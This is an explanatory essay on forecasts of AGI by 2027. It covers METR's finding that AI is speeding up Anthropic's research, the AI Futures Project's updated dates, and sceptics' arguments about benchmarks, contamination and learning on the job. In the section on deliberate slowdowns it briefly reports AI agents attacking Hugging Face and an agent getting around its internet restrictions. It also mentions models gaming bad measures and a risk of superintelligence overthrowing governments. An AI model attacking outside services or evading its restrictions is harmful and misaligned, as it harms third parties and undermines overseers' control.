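The scale matters so much because nobody observes capability directly. Suppose a new model scores 70% on a benchmark where the previous model scored 50%. The gain in capability is small if the newly solved tasks are only slightly harder than the ones the previous model could do, and large if they are much harder. An analyst who assumes that difficulty climbs steeply among the hardest tasks will therefore find faster recent progress from the same scores than one who assumes that it climbs gently. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration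 to explain.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is only the index catching up with their actual abilities. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make direct comparisons misleading. The first explanation favours the lower estimate, while the second leaves room for the higher one.

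A slow starting period could have a similar effect. METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If a more typical rate for that period was 30% higher, for example, an apparent acceleration of 1.9 times would shrink to about 1.5 times.

Public data also fit a smaller speedup better. Epoch's index, which covers all the leading developers, has grown by about 14 points a year since late 2024. If the whole field had doubled its pace in October 2025, time horizons should have begun to double about every two months, but METR's latest estimate is 3.6 months. Anthropic may still have doubled its own pace, because outsiders test models only after release and other companies may be moving more slowly. But the data do mean that the doubling applies only to Anthropic.

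Even at Anthropic, the finding applies only to tasks whose results are easy to check. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant but says it is unclear how well it applies to more complex work. METR shares this doubt but also says it might have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

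The hardest limitation to assess is the missing evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its broad conclusions, but it acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

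Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence for acceleration is stronger than the published evidence. He may be right, since METR's staff saw the hidden evidence and most of them still settled on a factor of two. But METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

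METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress. Other causes remain possible, including hiring, which one Anthropic researcher called probably the biggest factor. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

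The acceleration began in late 2025, when METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role. Those causes may still be raising the pace, so working out AI's share a year later would require knowing how quickly their effect faded.

The interviews offer a plausible mechanism. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that programming a single idea once took up to two days, so staff skipped some experiments. With AI, they now test far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji reactions, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October, roughly double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

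METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and it had criticised better-organised surveys before. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. People also tend to confuse doing a task faster with producing more of value. In a survey of AI users that METR (2026) published the same month, the median participant reported working three times as fast but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times.

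Even an accurate answer of 12 would not mean that research as a whole was going 12 times as fast. Suppose half the time needed for an advance goes on people's work and half on waiting for training runs to finish. If people work twice as fast, the advance arrives 1.33 times as fast. If they work four times as fast, it arrives 1.6 times as fast, and if they work 12 times as fast, 1.85 times as fast. The overall speedup stays below two unless the waiting time also shrinks, for instance because researchers choose experiments that need less computing.

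Under the same assumption, making all research 1.7 times as fast requires people to work almost six times as fast. Anyone who finds that implausible has a reason to doubt METR's guess of 80%. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay written before METR's report, called even a fourfold gain very unlikely. A fourfold gain there means the equivalent of staff doing four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, writing and thinking.

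There is some evidence for a moderate gain. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued in July that this implied coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. A twofold gain would fall well short of sixfold, although the models have improved since July.

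### What the companies say about automated research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much each task had been automated. Forecasts based on these two figures vary widely with the assumed growth curve. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100% around February 2028. If it follows the S-shaped curve common in the spread of new technology, it passes 90% around February 2027.

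Leading a task under supervision is also a weaker achievement than doing it unsupervised. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact parts of model training on their own, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

OpenAI makes similar claims, with a later target. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said it had built an automated "research intern" that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company's target is weak evidence about when it will succeed, but this one falls after the end of 2027, even though OpenAI has commercial reasons to sound optimistic.

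Anthropic's public statements on this question were more cautious than its private ones, even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public in November and might be suspected of exaggerating too. In August, it stated in a public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

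METR said the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to an Associated Press story, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The understatement matters because Anthropic has promised to act when its research accelerates past certain levels. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

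Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details would show other companies how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he promises Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. That analysis is to cover where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

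### From METR's estimate to a 2027 forecast

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR's two estimates imply a similar figure. With progress twice as fast and AI accounting for 80% of the increase, AI's factor is 1.8 if the causes add together, or 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 if they multiply.

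The uncertainty in the overall acceleration also makes AI's factor uncertain. The factor is about 1.2 by either calculation if the overall acceleration is only 1.3, and between 2.4 and 2.6 if it is 3.

Lifland and colleagues say that a factor of 1.7 is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, the project's 2025 scenario. Progress on most other measures had been behind that schedule. The new figure therefore gave them a reason to expect the scenario's later stages sooner than they would from the benchmark results alone.

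Lifland and colleagues use several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the milestone at which AI could replace a company's human researchers. The first extrapolates "research taste", or skill at deciding which experiments are worth running. Another uses a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep improving themselves ever faster without more hardware. The most elaborate uses the project's own computer model, which simulates many possible futures. They kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by the observed amount in November 2026.

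| Method | Date for SAR | What could make the date wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertain parameters | It leaves out any further speed-up from automation |
| Exponential extrapolation of staff's self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate, but the method also leaves out further automation |
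| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | The ratings come from Anthropic, and the method leaves out further speed-up |
| Growth in the productivity gain from each extra ECI point | December 2027, or July 2027 if meaningful automation began only in the past year | The later date relies on self-reports |
| Davidson's simple model | Sometime in 2027 | A software-only singularity may not happen |
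| The project's own model, filtered to match a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 | The unfiltered model had made such a speed-up very unlikely |

Five of the six methods give a date in 2027, but they share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. At least three use Anthropic's measurements or its employees' impressions, and the filtered model starts from METR's estimate. If Anthropic is unusual, or if the staff estimates are too high, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. But the simple extrapolations leave out the feedback from AI speeding up AI research, so their dates will be too late if that feedback is strong.

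The filtered model's date of February 2027 deserves the most suspicion. In August, even the version with the most aggressive assumptions, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Filtering discards all the simulations without that speedup, so the date depends on a small and unusual set. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026 moved the predicted date later, because the model then had a lower growth rate.

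Someone who trusted the August model should have been slow to accept the new figure. They would have started with a 4% chance that the true factor was at least 1.7, so the evidence would have to be 24 times as likely if that were true as if it were false to make the two equally probable. METR's guess of 80%, with its stated uncertainty, seems to be weaker evidence than that. Lifland and colleagues take seriously the alternative that the August model was badly wrong. They examined several possible faults in it but could not reach strong conclusions about which was responsible.

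Taking everything into account, all the forecasters on the project now expect SAR to arrive in 2027. Before the update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arrives before 2028.

TED-AI is much closer to what most people mean by AGI, so even these forecasters, who are among the most convinced that progress is accelerating, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at roughly 50%. They warned that they had published quickly and that the modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any error would undermine their main conclusions.

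### Was the acceleration predictable?

Mowshowitz thinks people should not have been surprised. The companies had been saying for months that AI was accelerating their work, and Anthropic's technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. He notes that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. He made only minor changes to his own views after METR's report because he had already made the major ones.

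The forecaster Peter Wildeford points to the gap between public and internal models, and argues that the acceleration in progress is visible only when the internal ones are included. He adds that companies run their AI with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary user, so they can do far more even with the same model. Benjamin Todd gets a similar date from Anthropic's automation figures. He expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of the year.

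Other well-informed people had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, who closely follows AI's effect on research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. It reasoned that research gives diminishing returns and that progress depends heavily on growth in computing power, so a large acceleration would require a remarkable increase in some other input. That reasoning is still a good objection to extrapolating the new pace, because AI labour can multiply quickly but chips take years to design and data centres years to build.

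METR looked for limits of this kind and found no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further progress over the following twelve months. Outsiders can't check that analysis because Anthropic redacted it. METR also says its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. A bottleneck might also appear only after the easier work has been automated. Writing code for an experiment is a well-specified task, but deciding which experiment is worth the computing time is not, and that decision could come to limit how fast research moves.

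The main uncertainty in the forecast is whether AI will acquire that judgment. Lifland and colleagues assume that research taste will keep improving along its recent trend, and in a typical run of their filtered model it reaches the level of a median human researcher by September 2026. But METR's researchers found nothing useful in the evaluations that AI models designed for them. Although this was only one task and isn't conclusive, it is direct evidence about judgment, whereas the research-taste figure is a setting in the forecasting model.

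### If companies slow down on purpose

The AI Futures Project bases its dates on the assumption that nobody will deliberately slow AI development by much. It hopes this assumption is wrong. It says companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher safe, and it calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

Companies had already paused some of their work in 2026. In August, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused training of its most capable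 models again in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, The Indian Express reports, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

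The effect of a slowdown depends on its length and on how close the milestone already is. The later of the two dates from the research-taste extrapolation is September 2027, ten months after the forecast. A complete three-month halt would delay the milestone to December, still within 2027. If companies instead worked at half speed from the start, the ten months would become twenty, and the date would be July 2028. For a method that gives December 2027, even a one-month halt would push the milestone into 2028.

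The pauses of 2026 were shorter and narrower than any of these. Training stopped on some models or in some environments, but researchers could still work on algorithms and plan later runs. During the months that include its partial pause, Anthropic finished training two of the unreleased models METR studied. Cancelling a public release slows research even less if employees can still use the model to help build its successor.

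## The case that high scores do not show general intelligence

Both arguments for AGI in 2027 rely on test scores. Most sceptics accept that the scores are rising quickly, but they deny that a high score shows general intelligence, because a developer can produce a high score without building a generally intelligent model.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, who worked at Google and later co-founded ARC Prize, made this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), five years before the first reasoning models. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill alone is a poor measure because developers can increase a system's skill as much as they like with data or built-in knowledge.

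Three quantities matter in his account. Priors are what a system knows before it starts learning, experience is what it meets while learning, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond that experience.

Two programs and a person could be equally good at a new board game, played on an eight-by-eight board, for different reasons. A programmer gave the first program a long list of strong openings and rules for judging positions. The second started with only the rules of the game and played ten million practice games. The person played thirty. The first program owes its skill mostly to priors and the second mostly to experience. A test that uses only positions from the practice games has zero generalisation difficulty, because a memorised table of moves would be enough. On a nine-by-nine board, or with an extra piece, players must work out something they didn't learn in practice.

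In simplified form, and averaged over many tasks, Chollet's definition is:

intelligence = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

He measures these terms by the length of computer programs. Difficulty, for instance, is the share of the shortest winning program that a player still has to find once it has the shortest program that handles the practice games. Nobody can calculate such lengths exactly, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring models. To take invented numbers, suppose the person and the self-taught program face a difficulty of 0.5 and both start with 10 units of priors, but the person needs 10 units of experience and the program needs 990. The person scores 0.025 and the program 0.0005, a fiftieth as much, although they play equally well.

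*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet himself allows that skill is the right measure when the task is all anyone wants from the system. A hospital that buys a program to read scans, for example, has no reason to care how many scans the developer needed to train it.

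This concession matters for forecasts about AI research. A system that gained its skill through enormous amounts of practice could still automate research if the work consists mostly of tasks that developers can specify in advance. But Chollet's objection applies in full if research constantly involves situations that nobody planned for.

### Training towards what a machine can check

Some sceptics think that AI companies are buying skill in this way. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, was for a long time one of the most widely read of these sceptics. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described a supply chain of firms that build practice environments, where AI models learn to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He couldn't see why people who expected AGI soon were so enthusiastic about this, since a human-like learner would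 pick up Excel at work, as a new accountant does.

The objection applies even when nobody cheats. Chollet had already noted that winning entries on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, are often too specialised to use on the real version of the problem. Their developers optimised one score, which made the entries worse in ways the score didn't measure.

A high score is weaker evidence of general ability when a narrow model could also get it through relevant practice. Suppose someone thinks it 20% likely that a model has general ability. They expect a high score 95% of the time from a general model and 80% of the time from a narrow model with a lot of relevant practice. A high score then raises the probability of general ability from 20% to only 23%. On a test unlike anything in the practice, those expectations might be 80% and 20%, and the same score would raise the probability to 50%.

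Earlier in 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argued that this kind of training requires more than a machine-checkable result. The developer must also be able to run the same task thousands of times from the same starting point. He used this to explain why models had improved so slowly at using ordinary computer programs, even though it is easy to check whether a model ordered the right item. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but they can't all go through the same checkout on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them.

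Developers can build copies of shops and email programs, and Patel expected this to become much cheaper as models got better at programming. But nobody can build a faithful copy of a court case, an election or a new company. Their results may take years, and nobody can rerun the events to see which decision mattered. A method like DeepSeek's compares several attempts at the same problem, so it cannot train a model on a single attempt.

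The expected gains are also uneven. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, models will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. But it puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, up from an earlier estimate of 15%.

Patel (2026) now makes the best reply to his own objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He argues that machines can check many of the results of AI research, so companies can train models to do this research even if they can't train them to run for office. One such result is how well a model predicts unseen text. Another could be how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that discoveries in AI tend to prove useful beyond the problem that prompted them.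 Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's readers, objected that defining the right measure is most of the work, because models learn to game a bad one. Patel answered with a study he had helped pay for, which compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Data explained more of the progress in pretraining than design did. The data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating artificial text, neither of which required expertise in any other field.

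This is a good answer for pretraining, but it addresses only part of Wu's objection, because a model can predict text extremely well and still be unable to manage a project. How quickly a model learns an unfamiliar game would be a far better measure of general ability, and it is close to what Chollet asked for in 2019.

### Leaked answers and faulty questions

A score can also mislead if test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. On SciEval, a set of science questions, GPT-4 answered 65% of the published physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones. Part of that gap may exist because the new questions were harder. GPT-4 is also a 2023 model without reasoning training, so the size of the effect could be quite different in current models.

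A more recent example is SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix faults in real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed (27.6% of the set) and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. In September, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

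Those percentages mean at least 82 problems, about 16% of the whole set, have faulty tests. A model that always wrote correct code, but never in the form those tests require, could score at most about 84%. Above that level, a higher score might reflect luck or familiarity with the expected solutions as much as better programming.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, also had errors. Epoch AI found them in 42% of all the problems and published a corrected version in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). That is a high error rate for a test that forecasters, including Todd, had used to judge progress.

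Leaked answers usually raise a model's score, however, while wrong answer keys usually lower the score of a model that solves the problems correctly. Faulty questions therefore can't explain why models approach full marks, and on a flawed test the best models may be better than their scores indicate. After the corrections, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

Contamination remains a serious explanation for high scores on public tests. But it can't explain how models recently solved some open problems in mathematics, because there were no known answers for them to memorise.

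### Learning on the job

Unlike people, current language models mostly don't get better at a job by doing it. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, this is because a model's knowledge is in its weights, which developers adjust in large batches before they release the model. The weights stay the same when a user praises the model or corrects a mistake, so the next conversation starts without the lesson unless someone puts it into the text the model reads.

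Continuing the training doesn't solve this. The same weights hold everything the model knows, so adjusting them for new material can overwrite old knowledge, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large models. In the human brain, the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in patterns that overlap very little, while the neocortex changes gradually.

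Patel argued in June 2025 that this gap would keep AI from doing most human work for years. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* reproduces a thread in which he said that big companies make little use of language models because it is hard to get ordinary human-like labour out of them, not because their managers are old-fashioned. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that the problem was important.

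Anthropic's staff were more optimistic. In August 2025, Dario Amodei said the company had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, Transformer reports. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. With five weeks of that year left, Patel still believed that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity.

The usual reply is that the weights needn't change. A model can use anything in its context window, the text it can consider at once, so it could keep a record of its work there. New employees often need about six months to become useful. If the window could hold six months of that record, the model could learn the job without further training.

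If an hour of work produces 20,000 tokens of documents, messages and reasoning, then six months of work, or about 1,000 hours, produces 20 million. A context window of one million tokens would hold the first 50 hours. Summaries would save space, but the model would have to predict which details will matter later.

In his essay on learning at work, Patel also wrote that models tend to perform worse as the context gets longer, and that Amodei had told him training on short contexts might be a cause. If skill at short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones, Patel argued, it is even less likely to carry over from office exercises to building a company. A model also loses whatever it learns in its context when the session ends, unless developers find a way to return it to the weights. He estimated that 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to running models for users, and almost none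 of that experience improves the model.

Another reply accepts the gap but denies that it matters much. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, the head of the Alignment Research Center explained how a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave people very little chance of competing with it. Christiano put the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if nobody slows down. A developer can also train the next model on what users reported about the last one, which is slower than learning on the job, but the gains accumulate.

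The strength of the objection therefore depends on the definition of AGI. A system without lasting memory would not meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but it might still be a Superhuman AI Researcher if it could finish each research project within one session and leave good notes for the next.

### Does the bar keep moving?

Defenders of the scores complain that sceptics choose a new test of intelligence each time a machine passes the last one, moving from playing chess to writing an essay to winning a medal in mathematics. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this habit, called the "AI effect", long before language models existed.

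Chollet answers that the complaint would be fair only if machines learned like people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability that could also be used to learn other things. A chess program's skill is not evidence of such an ability, because it may come from its programmers' intelligence. In his view, no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn many new skills.

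This argument is persuasive about a program that only plays chess, but less so about a single model that writes software, proves theorems and drafts contracts, because its developers can't have prepared it separately for every request. They have still prepared it for a great many requests, and nobody outside the companies knows the number.

It is fairer to judge the complaint by whether a sceptic named the criterion before seeing the result, as Chollet did. In 2019 he proposed his puzzles as a measure of a human-like form of general intelligence, and models have since come close to full marks on later versions. ARC Prize nevertheless says that GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness is not proof of AGI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the foundation's reason is that closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity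 of the real world. That is reasonable, but it also means that passing the test is weaker evidence of general intelligence than many people had hoped.

Marcus also has a written standard, a list of ten criteria he drew up with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. In September 2026 he estimated that Astra might meet one or two of them, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Publishing the list makes it harder to change the standard later, although Marcus is grading the models against criteria he helped write.

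People who announce AGI can just as easily lower the standard for it. Marcus was responding to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had declared that AGI had arrived. Marcus thought Huang had neither defined AGI adequately nor given enough evidence. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later say AGI arrived at around that model.

### Which sceptics have changed their minds

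Patel has revised his forecast the most. Early in 2026, he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected AI to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 plausible (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

One of his two main reasons is the evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, including METR's report on Anthropic. He also cites OpenAI's figures for the tenth of its researchers who use AI most. Their use of internal coding agents rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. These figures measure spending, though, and a researcher can spend seven times as much without getting seven times as much done.

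Patel's other reason is the speed of progress in mathematics, where models succeed through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. He thinks AI research rewards these strengths even more, because companies want methods that work and care little about theory. He borrows an example from Douglas, who argues that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since others had already identified its central idea. The example is suggestive, but Douglas chose it already knowing which of many ideas had succeeded.

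Patel still doesn't believe that high scores show general intelligence. He calls GPT-6 narrow, and says that it can solve a famous open problem in mathematics but can't do his video editor's job. He now believes that narrow skill at AI research is enough, because it could produce as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. Much of his evidence also moved the AI Futures Project, so his change of mind doesn't count as separate support for an early date.

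Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, changed his view of programming more clearly than his view of AGI. In *Daily AI Report from D.C*, Twyman contrasts Karpathy's October 2025 forecast that AGI was a decade away with his astonishment at new coding agents that December. Karpathy wrote in December that the agents were transforming his profession, but that remark is not a new forecast for AGI, and both remarks came before the results of autumn 2026. Twyman adds that Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought early in 2026 that AI development was in a slump and changed his mind about two months later. Even so, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives four reasons why long timelines are still possible.

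Others have not changed their minds. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, still calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). It is harder to tell whether Chollet has changed his. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (October 2026) reprinted his remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, but he made that remark in 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

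### How late the late forecasts are

If benchmark scores reveal little about general intelligence, they are also poor evidence that it is far away. People who doubt the scores have to rely more on other evidence, such as how long earlier technologies took to develop or how many problems researchers still have to solve, and the dates they predict vary widely.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus collects forecasts continuously, and its medians below are from late July. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives the most recent forecast, by the researcher Ege Erdil.

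| Forecaster | Event | Median date | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | July 2026 |

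The 2050 date depends heavily on the institute's demanding definition of AGI, which a system could fail to meet even if it transformed programming and science. The date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel will agree by 2100 that AGI exists, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Without the assumption, their median date would be later than 2050.

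Every forecast in the table except Erdil's predates GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If Patel is right about narrow systems, that underestimate matters even under the institute's broad definition.

Erdil knew the autumn's results when he made his forecast. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of the same outcome above 50%. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed, but he expects full automation only 13 years after that.

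## Whether reasoning training transfers to unfamiliar problems

Much of the sceptics' case depends on the claim that practice on checkable problems makes a model better at similar problems and not much else. Ordinary benchmarks can't test this well, because companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders don't know which problems a model has practised. Some researchers therefore train models themselves, or invent new problems, and change one feature of the problems at a time.

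Their results partly support each side. Reasoning models often beat ordinary ones on problems far from competition mathematics, so some of what they learn transfers. But the gains are uneven, and some models fail after changes to a problem that would hardly trouble a person. The worst failures come from very small models or models released in early 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

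### Four ways a problem can be unfamiliar

Suppose a model has practised two exercises: adding three-digit numbers and reversing the digits of a number. A new problem can differ from this practice in four ways:

- **Content:** subtract one number from another.
- **Length:** add two thirty-digit numbers.
- **Format:** add two three-digit numbers written out in words.
- **Combination:** add two numbers, then reverse the digits of the result.

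Researchers call each of these changes a distribution shift. A person who understands addition could handle the longer sum, the sum in words and the two-step problem without another lesson, but would have to learn subtraction. Failure on new content such as subtraction is therefore weak evidence of shallow learning, while failure after any of the other changes suggests that the model learned something narrower than the skill.

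Real work often changes in several ways at once. A bookkeeper who moves from a shop to a hospital meets unfamiliar charges, longer records and different forms. If a model made the same move and failed, it would be hard to tell which change caused the failure.

### New combinations of familiar steps

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models from scratch on letter puzzles, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. The puzzles use two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns ABCD into NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns ABCD into BCDA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write out the steps, usually called a "chain of thought", before its answer.

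The models got the whole chain right 100% of the time when the test used the same pairs of operations as the training. The researchers then trained models on three of the four possible pairs (replace twice, replace then move, and move then replace) and tested them on the fourth, move twice. These models had practised moving letters as both the first and the second step, but they got only 0.01% of the chains right.

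The errors suggest that the models were copying familiar patterns. On the move-twice test, their written steps were always correct, but their final answers were almost always wrong. In another test, the researchers trained models only on replacing letters and then moving them, and tested the models on the reverse order. Both orders turn ABCD into OPQN. The models always gave the right answer, but their written steps were always wrong.

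Exact-match scoring overstates the failure, because it counts one wrong letter the same as nonsense. Zhao and colleagues also measured edit distance, where zero is a perfect match. It was 0.13 for new combinations of trained operations and 0.30 for operations absent from training, so the models' answers were closer when training had covered the individual steps.

The failure was also easy to repair. The models quickly learned the new pattern after further training on data in which just 0.015% of the examples, or 15 in 100,000, were unfamiliar problems. A sceptic can reply that a system with general ability wouldn't need those examples. But if so few examples can fill a gap, a company can fill many of the gaps it knows about. This supports forecasts about AI research, where companies can watch their own models fail, more than forecasts about every kind of work.

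Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let B be the largest possible error on one problem, and let Δ be the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. Then, with high probability:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

If errors run from 0 to 1, then B is 1, and the formula's upper limit on error is 1 or more whenever Δ is at least 0.5. Every model meets that limit, so it is uninformative. A model that practised three-digit sums and then faces four-digit sums has a Δ of 1, whether or not it has learned to add. The theorem therefore allows for failure on unfamiliar problems but does not imply it, so the argument depends on the experiments.

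The best objection to the experiments is that they gave the models little reason to learn a general method. A model trained on only two operations can do well by memorising the pairs, whereas a commercial model is trained on thousands of operations in countless combinations. The researchers also trained their models to imitate worked examples rather than using reinforcement learning. They still found similar patterns in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and in two larger existing models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, after further training on the puzzles. But they acknowledge that the letter puzzles may not capture the richness of natural language, and that nobody can measure how much a test differs from a commercial model's secret training data.

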